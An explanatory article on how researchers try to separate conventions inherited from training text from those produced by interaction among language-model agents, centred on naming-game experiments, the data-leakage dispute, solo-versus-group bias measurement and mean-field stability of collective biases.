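# Learned from human text or produced by interaction? How experiments try to separate the two in language models, and where they fail

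## What is being separated, and how group experiments with language models work

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. When researchers put several copies of such a model into a group and let them respond to each other over many rounds, the group often settles on a shared pattern, such as a word for an object, an opinion or a habit of cooperating. The pattern may come from training, since all the copies learned from much the same human writing. It may also have formed during the exchanges, because each copy's answers depended on the answers it had received. Both explanations may be true at once, and a growing number of experiments try to tell them apart.

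In this research, an agent is a language model that an experimenter supplies with a prompt, a role and a record of past exchanges, and then asks to act. A population is a set of interacting agents, often copies of one model.

### From training to a choice

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of mostly human writing. As Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's output, typically start out random, and training adjusts them to improve its predictions. Post-training then uses examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers.

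The result is a conditional policy: a probability for each possible action in each possible context. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, write such a policy out in full for a game in which an agent chooses between two words and remembers its last five rounds. The model gives every candidate for the next piece of text a score. The experimenters keep only the scores *w* of the permitted words and convert them into probabilities:

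$$P(i) = \frac{e^{w_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{w_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how closely the model sticks to its highest-scoring word. Each remembered round has four possible records (own word and partner's word, two options each), so an agent that remembers up to five rounds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memory states. One probability for each state describes how the agent plays.

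In most of these experiments, the weights do not change while the agents interact. An agent that seems to have learned its partners' word is the same network with a different record of the interaction as input. If the experimenter erased that record, the agent would choose each word with the same probability as in the first round.

In other research on artificial communication, the agents' weights change during the experiment. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), a hundred agents play ten million rounds, with their weights updated after every round. When the experimenters updated the weights only after every 10, 100 or 500 rounds, communication succeeded less often and the agents shared fewer conventions. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, contrast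 language-model agents with the blank-slate learners that earlier multi-agent research mostly used. The question of what an agent inherited from human text scarcely arises for blank-slate learners, which were not trained on any, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about how people behave towards each other.

### The naming game

Much of the evidence comes from the naming game, a simple model of how a group without a leader comes to use one name for one thing. *The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) describes the standard version, in which each agent keeps a list of names. A randomly chosen speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer also has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.

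Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, turned the game into an experiment with people. Two players at a time saw a picture of a face and simultaneously typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how many others were taking part. In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, a single name reached the whole group between rounds 20 and 22. Where each player had only four fixed neighbours, no common name formed in 25 rounds.

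The version for language models keeps this design. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), a program draws two agents at random, and each picks a word from a short list that is shuffled every time. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points; if they differ, both lose 50. The prompt contains the rules and the agent's last five rounds, with the score. It never mentions a population, and agents are rewarded only for agreeing with their current partner.

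Four agents are enough to show the mechanism. They choose between the words Q and M with the probabilities that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With an empty memory, the model chooses almost evenly, picking M with probability 0.508. The sequence below could occur by chance.

| Pairing | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | Both memories are empty. Agent 1 picks Q, agent 2 picks M. | Mismatch |
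| Agents 3 and 4 | Both memories are empty. Both pick M. | Match |
| Agents 1 and 3 | Agent 1 switches to the word it last saw, M (probability 0.951). Agent 3 repeats M (0.990). | Match |
| Agents 2 and 4 | Agent 2 switches to the word it last saw, Q (0.995). Agent 4 repeats M (0.990). | Mismatch |
| Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 repeats M (1.000 after rounding). Agent 2 goes back to M (0.848). | Match |

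Three of the four agents most recently matched on M. Agent 4, whose last partner played Q, will probably try Q next (probability 0.841) and lose points if its new partner plays M. No agent has tried to get all four to agree, and none could see the whole group. M's lead began in the second pairing, when two agents with nothing to guide them both happened to choose M.

Researchers who study conventions call an outcome of this kind emergent. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) use the word for coordinated behaviour across a population that arises from purely local interactions, without a central institution. They define a convention as the outcome everyone expects when two or more actions would serve equally well.

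This definition concerns how order arises and leaves open where the agents' dispositions came from. The people in Centola and Baronchelli's groups had been naming things all their lives, and the name they came to share still counts as emergent. Some researchers use the word more strictly. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which works with agents that have as little prior knowledge as possible, contrasts emergent structure with structure inherited from the training text. If a population forms a convention entirely through habits learned from human writing, the convention can be emergent in the looser sense but not in the stricter one, so two researchers may agree on all of an experiment's results and still disagree about whether anything emerged.

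### What "it comes from the data" can mean

The claim that a pattern comes from the training data can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The narrowest possibility is that the model recalls a published result. Papers on the naming game go back to the 1990s, and a model's training text may well include them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to the experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues. By "data leakage" they mean that the training data contains the experiment, or results like it, so the model can reproduce a known outcome.

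A model may also have learned a general habit from human text, such as repeating a choice that has just worked or adopting the word the other party used. It could learn these habits even if its training data contained no papers on naming games, because people constantly do both things and write about them. An unfamiliar game would keep the model from relying on a paper it remembers, but the model might still follow such a habit. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may already tend to repeat successful choices, but they don't think this rules out calling the resulting convention emergent.

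Post-training can add preferences that were weak or absent after pretraining. If raters reward agreeable answers, the finished model may give way to a partner more readily than the pretrained one would. Flint and colleagues suspect that their agents' initial leanings towards certain words reflect statistical regularities in the pretraining text, and that post-training and the wording of the prompt probably also contribute. They could not separate these three influences in their set-up.

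The last possibility is that a model learned the trait from text another model wrote. Developers generate some training text with existing models and collect the rest from the web, which now contains a good deal of model output. A trait learned this way comes from the data, but perhaps not from any human author. It may have begun in the earlier model's post-training, in which case a researcher would not find its source in human writing.

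### What interaction can do

Agreement alone does not show that agents influenced each other. For example, 24 copies of a model that always answers "A" will agree without ever interacting. Baronchelli lists three ways a population can settle on one of several options: its members reason their way to it, they share a bias towards it, or the options are equivalent and their interactions lead them to one by chance. Only the last requires the members to interact.

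An interaction effect is therefore a difference that appears when agents respond to each other and is absent when they act alone. In the naming game, researchers compare individual bias with collective bias. Individual bias is an agent's preference among equivalent words before it has met anyone, which researchers measure by the probability of each word when the agent's memory is empty. Collective bias is the population's tendency to settle on one word more often than the others, which they measure by running the game many times and counting the outcomes. A single run that ends on M provides almost no evidence about bias, because chance alone may have decided it. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) calls this possibility stochastic sampling and lists it with collective reasoning and systematic bias as candidate explanations of any consensus among language models.

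Interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a preference. In an invented example of strengthening, agents that choose a word 55% of the time when alone might agree on it in 90% of runs when they interact. Interaction creates a preference when agents with no initial leaning form groups that favour one word. Flint and colleagues observed a reversal when Llama agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" turned towards "gay" in groups of six or more.

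The four agents above show how a preference can be created. Agent 2 had played M and seen Q, then played Q and seen M. After that history, the model returns to M with probability 0.848. If Q and M trade places throughout, it returns to Q with a probability of only 0.451. So an agent that wavers between the words tends to choose M, although the model is very nearly neutral at the start, and over many rounds such differences add up. The weights determined both probabilities before any agents met. The difference doesn't show in an agent's first round because it depends on memories that the agent gets only from exchanges with others.

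### Explanations that predict the same thing

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, so the data cannot show which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) illustrates the broader problem with a shopping example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

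The naming game raises the same difficulty. When an agent repeats M after a match, one explanation is that it is reproducing what papers on coordination games describe, and another is that it has a general habit of repeating what worked. Suppose that both give the repetition a probability of 0.99, and that they agree in the same way about every other memory. Then any transcript *D* of the game is exactly as probable under the first explanation, *E*₁, as under the second, *E*₂:

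$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid E_1)}{P(D \mid E_2)} \times \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)} = 1 \times \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}$$

A reader who thought recall twice as likely as habit before the experiment should still think so afterwards, however many times it is run. But the two explanations are equivalent only for a given set of observations. A different experiment, in which recall and habit lead to different choices, could in principle separate them. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that researchers can make much progress this way without strict control over the training text, which users of commercial models do not have.

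### Who needs the answer

Some social scientists use populations of agents to study human society, and how useful such a simulation is depends on where its patterns come from. Flint Ashery and colleagues, who do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people, note that if agents behaved exactly like humans, researchers could justifiably use them to test how norms hold up under a pandemic or a war. Recall would undermine such a test, because a population that reproduces published findings will agree with the literature even where the literature is wrong, so its agreement adds no evidence. General habits learned from human text are less of a problem if the agents have them about as strongly as people do, since the simulation is meant to capture human habits.

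Language models can reach a familiar end state through an unfamiliar process. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every language model that formed a convention did so faster than the classical naming game, which needs a median of 2,076 interactions. The slowest was about twice as fast and the fastest 28 times as fast. The naming game is a theoretical model, so this comparison does not directly measure how far the language models differ from people.

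The origin of a pattern determines where safety testers of deployed agents need to look for it. Safety evaluations almost always describe one agent responding on its own, Quadir notes in an account of the group-size study for City St George's, University of London. That is adequate if the unwanted behaviour shows up in any single copy, and retraining the model may then remove it. If the behaviour appears only after certain histories of interaction, testers have to run whole groups, and the remedy may be to change the number of agents, what they remember or which of them communicate. Group size can matter. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compares groups of 20 to 500 agents and concludes that the larger ones are probably at least as susceptible as groups of 50. Part of this literature uses "misalignment" in a narrow sense. Flint and colleagues mean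 a gap between what agents prefer alone and what the group settles on, which need not conflict with any human value.

The distinction also matters for deciding who is responsible for harm. Ferrarotti and colleagues warn that accountability for errors and harms becomes harder to trace as agents learn from each other. If every copy of a model already has a harmful habit, the company that trained it is probably responsible, but if the habit forms only in a particular arrangement of agents, whoever arranged them is probably at least partly responsible.

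## The naming-game dispute: new convention or recalled result?

Flint Ashery and colleagues published their naming-game experiment in *Science Advances* in May 2025. Barrie and Törnberg posted a critique later that month, and the experimenters replied in June. The two sides accept most of the same observations but disagree about what can be concluded from them.

### What the populations did

The experimenters built each population from copies of a single model. They used four models: Meta's Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the standard game, 24 agents chose from ten letters. Whichever model was used, each population came to agree on one letter. All except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so within 15 population rounds, a unit of time that grows with the size of the group. Llama 3 populations also agreed when they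 had 200 agents, and when they chose from all 26 letters.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they hardly needed to interact to agree, because agents with empty memories already preferred "A" to every other letter, and the populations settled on it. The pair Q and M was more informative, because no model showed a statistically significant preference between them before play began. Llama 3 agents initially chose Q very slightly more often than M, in 2,565 of 5,000 trials, but their populations settled on M in all 40 runs.

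The experimenters then tested how firmly a population held to its convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and introduced a committed minority, a few agents that always played the other letter. The last two columns of the table show how many committed agents it took to switch the rest to their letter.

| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
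|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The Llama 3 thresholds are not strictly comparable with the others, since those agents remembered three rounds instead of five and the experimenters ran each condition three times instead of ten. The evidence for a collective bias is also weaker for Claude than for Llama. Claude's 40 runs split 26 to 14, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Even for Llama 3, the bias depended on the pair of letters. X beat Y in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

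### Whether a rule in the code forced agreement

Barrie and Törnberg first object that, after a match, the simulation code cuts each agent's word list down to the matched word, as in the classical naming game, and so makes another match on that word more likely. If this rule caused the result, we would learn little about language models from the experiment.

In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. They say the puzzle is how a population reaches one convention when different pairs first agree on different words. This is a fair reason to study the naming game, but it does not show that the language models contributed anything.

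The original paper contains better evidence on this point. Its prompt lists all the available words in every round, and its supplement describes pruning only for the theoretical model. Even with both letters available, Llama 3.1 repeated a letter after a first match so reliably that forcing it to would have changed only about one choice in a hundred. Pruning also treats Q and M alike, so it cannot explain why populations favour M.

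Later work gives further reason to doubt that the rule produced the result. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) represents each agent by its choice probabilities for every memory state, with no word list to prune, and reports that this closely reproduces the dynamics of populations simulated with the language models. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, GPT-4o agents reached consensus without explicit rewards. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) summarizes recent studies as showing that populations of language models reach consensus and that the outcome depends on the model.

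### Whether the agents were recalling a known result

The second objection is data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg argue that a model that recognises the game may play towards agreement because its training data describes such games as ending that way. They gave 14 models the rules from the original prompt and asked each model three questions, ten times each: whether the setup resembled any existing theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand.

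Most models identified the task as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted global convergence. The title of Barrie and Törnberg's critique claims only that emergence and leakage are observationally equivalent, but in the abstract they call leakage the better explanation. The test cannot support that stronger claim, because it shows that the models had relevant knowledge, not that this knowledge drove their choices.

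Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that recall would have led to the wrong behaviour. In the sample answer that Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 predicts that rational players will stick with their first successful choice. Suppose agents 1 and 2 first match on M, agents 3 and 4 first match on Q, and all four then keep their letter for good. Four of the six pairings will always fail, and the population will never agree. Since the populations in the experiment did agree, their agents cannot have been following this rule rigidly.

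A model could, however, have learned a more flexible rule, which is to keep a choice that worked and to adopt the partner's choice after a failure. The probabilities that the experimenters measured for Llama 3.1 are close to this. They also suggest that the model had not recalled a good solution to the game in its prompt, which describes 100 rounds with one partner. After a first mismatch, each agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter. If the same two agents met again, they would fail a second time whenever both switched or neither did. With the switching probabilities from the earlier four-agent example, the chance of that is:

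$$0.951 \times 0.995 + 0.049 \times 0.005 \approx 0.946$$

When partners are drawn at random from a large group, the same habit does little harm and helps a popular letter spread. A general tendency to adopt the other party's word explains this behaviour better than knowledge of how two players should coordinate. Barrie and Törnberg asked only about the best move after a success, so their questions could not have revealed this tendency.

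Populations changed letters when they included committed minorities, which refutes a script with a fixed ending. A population replaying such a script would have ignored the committed agents, and one that simply knew to keep a winning convention would have kept it. But a learned habit of adapting would lead to the same reversals. When an agent that follows the convention meets a committed agent, their letters don't match, and the first agent may then try the other letter. Enough of these meetings can switch the whole group.

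It seems unlikely that the agents were instead recalling published work on tipping points. No agent had any information about the committed share of the population, or even about whether there was a population. The measured thresholds also ranged from zero to 67%, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of about 25% from experiments with people. In their reply, they describe the minority results as matching predictions from human experiments. The results do match in that a tipping point exists, but for most of these models its position differs.

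The reply emphasises Llama 3.1, whose populations switched from Q to M without any committed agents. A model following the recommended strategy should have stayed with Q, which had succeeded in every round it remembered. But the experimenters had created the initial consensus on Q by filling the agents' memories. When Llama 3.1 populations started with empty memories, none of the 40 runs settled on Q. The model evidently favours M strongly enough to override a record of success with Q. This counts against the theory that it was recalling a published result, though the tendency to favour M must still have come from training in some way.

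Finally, the two letters are equivalent, and no publication reports that M beats Q, so the models had no known winner to recall. This is a good argument that they did not recall which letter wins, but they could still have recalled the more general finding that some letter will win, which is in the literature. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they chose a coordination game partly to avoid recalled results. Experiments with people have established the usual outcome of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When the researchers informally questioned models about that game in early 2024, most cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

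Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by an origin in the data. Barrie and Törnberg mainly mean recall of published findings, but their claim that a model may be reflecting its training data back at researchers also covers general habits learned from human text. The reply disputes recall but accepts the habits, so its evidence will not persuade a critic who thinks that inherited habits are enough to make the convention unoriginal. Neither side says much about the two other possible origins, post-training and text written by earlier models.

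### Asking a model what it recognises

Asking a model to name the game takes little effort and is possible even when its training data are secret. But the answer is weak evidence about why the model acts as it does, because a capable model can usually name a familiar game whether or not the name affects its play.

Naming the game is weak evidence that a model is playing from recall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model playing from recall would name the game 95% of the time and a model playing from habit would do so 90% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds and sees the model name the game should raise the probability of recall only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. A failure to name the game would be more informative and would lower the probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or about 33%. But a model that fails to name the game may still be drawing on a text that it cannot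 identify.

The wording of the questions adds to the problem. Asking for the optimal move after a success implies that there is one, and asking how a game will converge globally implies that it will. The reply uses the same method and has the same difficulty. It asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing a single player or a population, and every answer was a single player. The reply takes this as a sign that the models were not drawing on research about naming games, most of which concerns populations. But the prompt mentions only Player 1 and Player 2, so the models may have been reading it correctly. Some of the more capable models added that the best strategy would be different in a population.

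An interview also puts the model in a different situation from the game. Barrie and Törnberg's models could write several paragraphs about coordination before making a prediction. In the original experiment, agents had to give their choice before any reasons, and the experimenters capped the output at six tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent therefore couldn't write down that it was in a coordination game and reason from there. Recognizing the game might still have influenced the choice inside the network, but an interview cannot detect that.

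*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes this kind of questioning a routine check. Its September 2026 version covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. For each study, the researchers gave six recent models the original instructions, told them to forget those instructions, and asked them to infer the user's intention and name the social phenomenon under study. The models identified the phenomenon in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 95% for bargaining games, 63% for coordination games and 8% for simulations of crowd movement.

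In an earlier pilot review of 39 papers, which included the naming-game experiment, older models had a recognition rate of 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models. That may be right, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, which could explain some of the difference.

People also recognise experiments. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 hypnosis study in which the effect being tested appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Comparing subjects who know about an experiment with those who don't is more useful than measuring only how many recognise it, because the comparison shows whether that knowledge is related to their behaviour.

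*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* makes a similar comparison for 12 small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outside the game, the study asked each model whether it could name the experiment from its instructions. The answers did not predict any of the behaviour measured in the study's tests for memorised results. This is evidence against the assumption that models play as they do because they recognise the experiment. However, 12 models is a small sample, and larger models might behave differently.

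Another approach is to name the experiment in the prompt and see whether behaviour changes. Unlike an interview, this tests the effect of an intervention. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses the term "paradigm-label gating" for an effect that appears when, and only when, the prompt contains the experiment's name. However, the label may prompt the model to recall a study, or its words may simply indicate how to behave, as the word "conformity" might. The paper's experiments tested agents alone or with scripted peers, so the findings may not apply to populations that interact freely.

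### Checks on simulated societies

Recognition is one of six concerns in *The PIMMUR Principles*. PIMMUR stands for profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Agents should have varied backgrounds, respond to what other agents actually do, and carry information from one round to the next. The instructions should not push them towards the expected result or let them infer the hypothesis, and researchers should compare the results with data from people, not only with a theoretical model. Of the studies reviewed, 91.1% broke at least one principle and only 14 satisfied all six.

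The researchers also repeated five published experiments under stricter conditions. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Removing that instruction cut the average share of agents who ended up believing the news from 56% to 33%. But in a simulation of how friendships form, a few agents still became far more popular than the rest after the researchers stopped telling newcomers how many friends each agent had.

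The experiment closest to the naming-game dispute concerned psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, which holds that groups of three tend towards stable patterns, such as three mutual friends or two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who liked whom and asked for a new opinion, 60.7% of the trios were balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. Under the stricter conditions, the share was 34.4%. When the researchers introduced the changes separately, the one intended to keep agents unaware of the hypothesis lowered the share by 26 points, and giving agents different personalities lowered it by 14.

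Agents citing a theory while they decide is better evidence of recall than their answers to questions afterwards. But the 26-point drop has more than one possible cause. To hide the hypothesis, the researchers replaced the stated relationships with a group conversation from which agents had to work out who liked whom. An agent that misjudged those relationships could fail to produce a balanced trio even if it was trying to.

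The principles exempt studies that only test whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way, without treating it as a model of human society. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe their experiment in those terms. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) goes further in favor of such experiments, arguing that emergence is easy to produce and that populations of language models clearly show it. But on its account, those populations have no stake in the outcome. Cooperation and the punishment of free riders are interesting because an individual could do better by acting against the group. In the naming game, an agent gains only by matching its partner, so success is little evidence that language models can stand in for people where interests conflict.

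In the *Benchmarking* study, six of the 12 models formed a convention at the earliest moment the test could detect one. For the five with complete records, the first 20 interactions all matched on the first of ten names. Its author, Raad Bin Tareaf, first concluded that the agents were retrieving a known result, but a check of the experimental setup overturned that explanation. All the agents had seen the same list in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable answer with the first name. Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided the list-order problem by shuffling the lists.

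When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own ordering of the names and replaced unreadable answers with a random name, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. The agents now had mismatches to resolve, so some negotiation was taking place, but they still settled on the same name as before. The name's position in the list could no longer explain that, so the remaining explanation was that the agents already preferred the name before the game began.

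## Testing an agent alone before testing the group

Agents may already prefer a name before the game begins, so an experimenter has to measure that preference before attributing any result to interaction. The most common design measures the bias of agents tested alone, then the bias of the group, and treats any difference between the two as an effect of interaction.

Flint and colleagues, writing in *PNAS* in August 2026, point out that the vast majority of studies compare a population with a single agent in this way, usually at one group size. They keep the comparison but also examine the steps between the single agent and the population, including how an agent chooses after every possible history and what groups of different sizes then do.

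### The solo baseline

Flint Ashery and colleagues found no preference between Q and M before play. They collected 10,000 first choices from each model (5,000 from Llama 3) and counted a model as unbiased if a binomial test gave a p-value of at least 0.05. When there were ten letters to choose from, Llama 2 and Claude passed a similar test, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had clear favourites. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) also check for bias in the first round of a naming game with 16 agents on fixed networks.

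A model can pass such a test and still have a small preference. With 10,000 samples the standard error is half a percentage point, so the test will often miss a preference of less than about one point. Flint and colleagues avoid sampling error by reading the model's probabilities directly, but they still need a cut-off. They count an agent as neutral if its first choice is within roughly 0.7 of a percentage point of an even split.

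More samples or a stricter cut-off would fix this problem, but would not help with a preference that appears only after agents interact.

### A bias that the baseline cannot find

Suppose two agents play each other repeatedly and choose between A and B. In the first round, each picks A or B with equal probability. After a match, both choose that letter in every later round. After a mismatch, each picks A with probability 0.6, independently of the other.

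They match on A at once with probability 0.25 and on B with probability 0.25. Otherwise they mismatch, and in the next round both pick A with probability 0.36, both pick B with probability 0.16, or they mismatch again and repeat the process. Of the pairs that start with a mismatch, the share that ends on A is therefore 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Altogether:

$$P(\text{settle on A}) = 0.25 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.596$$

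The pair settles on A about 59.6% of the time, but an experimenter who tested either agent alone before play would find an even split, no matter how many samples they took. Changing the two probabilities produces other kinds of gaps between the solo test and the pair's result.

| Chance of picking A in the first round | Chance of picking A after a mismatch | Pairs that settle on A |
|---|---|---|
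| 50% | 60% | 59.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 40.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 60% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% |

The agents in the first two rows look the same in a solo test, but pairs in the first row lean the opposite way from pairs in the second. In the fourth row, each agent prefers B at the start, but most pairs end on A.

The last row shows that the comparison can also miss an interaction effect. Single agents choose A half the time and half the pairs settle on A, so the difference is zero. But two agents that never interacted would match in only half of all rounds, while the interacting pairs eventually match in every round. To detect this effect, the experimenter has to compare how often the agents agree rather than which letter they settle on.

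Flint Ashery and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1, which chose almost evenly in the first round. In the second, it picked M with a statistically neutral probability of 0.487, averaged over the four equally likely memories. In the third, the probability was 0.563, averaged over the eight likeliest memories, and the lean towards M was far too large to be chance. A solo test covering only the first two rounds would have missed this bias.

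### Measuring every memory

The remedy is to test the agent alone but with a history in its prompt. Flint and colleagues do this for every possible history. With two words and a memory of five rounds, there are 1,365 histories, as counted earlier.

The agent must write its word before its reasons, so the word always comes at a known position in the answer. The researchers give the model each memory in turn, read its probabilities for the two permitted words at that position and store them. They then simulate a population without running the model again. A program draws two agents, looks up the stored probabilities for their memories, uses them to pick each agent's word at random and updates both memories.

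The update adds the new exchange and, once the memory is full, drops the oldest. Both words remain available whatever an agent has just matched on, so the update avoids the pruning of word lists that Barrie and Törnberg objected to. Most populations still reach agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, by contrast, keeps the classical rule that a success wipes out all other words, and uses the language model only to answer yes or no when it hears a word. Agreement there results partly from a rule the experimenters imposed, so it is weaker evidence about the models.

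A stored table is only useful if its probabilities match the behavior of the model it came from. Flint and colleagues checked this for Microsoft's Phi-4 with "his" and "her", using the 64 possible memories of exactly three rounds. For each memory, they had the model generate 1,000 answers in the usual way and compared the frequencies with the stored probability. The difference was significant at the 5% level for four of the 64 memories, and chance alone would produce about three.

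They also compared whole populations in three combinations of model and word pair. Populations simulated from the stored tables closely matched those in which the model answered every time. This second check is coarser because it used only 50 direct runs for each group size, or 20 for Llama. With so few runs, the measured share won by a word could be off by 7 to 11 percentage points through chance alone.

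### What the populations did

The study covers four models (Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman" or "American" and "Mexican". The researchers chose these pairs because earlier work had found language models prone to bias on them. They ran 1,000 simulated populations of 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair.

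Interaction amplified some preferences. Individual Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations of them chose "Mexican" even more reliably. In other cases, interaction created a preference where the solo test found none, as with "African" over "White" in both Llama and GPT-4o populations. It also reversed the preference between "straight" and "gay" described earlier, in GPT-4o as well as Llama populations.

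The pair "her" and "his" resembles the first two rows of the invented table. All four models had nearly the same first-round tendencies, but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". The rules of the game were the same, so the difference must come from how the models respond to their histories.

Flint and colleagues compared these results with a version of the classical naming game in which experience never changes an agent's bias. That version can amplify a preference, but it cannot induce or reverse one. Phi-4 behaved most like this version, but still departed strongly from it on five of the eleven pairs. A single number for each agent's bias is therefore not enough to explain the outcomes, although a full table of the agent's responses is enough to reproduce them.

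Group size changed the results as well. GPT-4o is neutral between "White" and "African" before play, and its populations increasingly favoured "African" as they grew:

| Agents | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

The interaction effect has no single size because it depends on the number of agents tested. An experimenter would report a modest effect with three agents and a total one with a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain also varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", whereas the outcome for QwQ populations choosing between "Black" and "White" still varied from run to run at around 10,000 agents.

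Large Llama populations stayed divided between "old" and "young" and between "less" and "more", and a few small QwQ populations failed to settle on "husband" or "wife". These failures show that the game itself does not force agreement.

The findings held when the researchers varied the payoffs, the memory length and the temperature. In a richer version where agents also gave each other short reasons for their choices, populations still developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these still grew with group size. However, the researchers say reversal needs more testing in this version.

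### Why large populations become predictable

In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide the winner. In a large one, such accidents mostly cancel out, and the average tendency of the agents takes over. Flint and colleagues describe this limit with a mean-field equation, which ignores individual agents and follows the share of the population in each memory state:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ijk}\, x_i x_j - x_k$$

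Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents whose memory is *k*. The sum is the rate at which agents enter that state. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* in a proportion *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ of meetings, and *P*ᵢⱼₖ, which comes from the stored table, is the probability that the first agent then has memory *k*. The last term is the rate at which agents leave the state when they have a new exchange.

A fixed point is a set of shares at which the two terms balance, so the population stops changing. Full agreement on a word is a fixed point if an agent whose memory contains only matches on that word is certain to repeat it. The fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

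The invented agents show how this works. Put a very large number of them in one population, let them meet at random, and let each remember only its last round. Call the share of choices that are A *s*. A meeting produces a match on A with probability *s*² and a mismatch with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), after which an agent picks A with probability 0.6. The full equation then reduces to:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -s + s^2 + 0.6 \times 2s(1-s) = 0.2\,s(1-s)$$

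The right-hand side is zero when everyone plays A or everyone plays B, so both are fixed points. It is positive anywhere in between, so the share of A rises. Agreement on A is therefore stable, while agreement on B is unstable because a few agents playing A would start a drift away from it. A very large population that starts evenly split will always end on A, whereas two agents with the same dispositions end on A only 59.6% of the time.

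In most of the real combinations, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or agreement on either word is. Flint and colleagues' stability figures show that both agreements are stable for GPT-4o with "White" and "African". Large populations that start with empty memories always reach "African", but the theory predicts that a population already agreed on "White" would stay there if only a few agents wavered. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* also found that the outcome depended on the starting point, in a different set-up where agents had no memory but saw everyone's current opinion. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to the first. When 90% started with the second, nearly all groups stayed with it.

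The equation also accounts for the populations that never agreed. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so the population drifts away from both. With "old" and "young", agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable.
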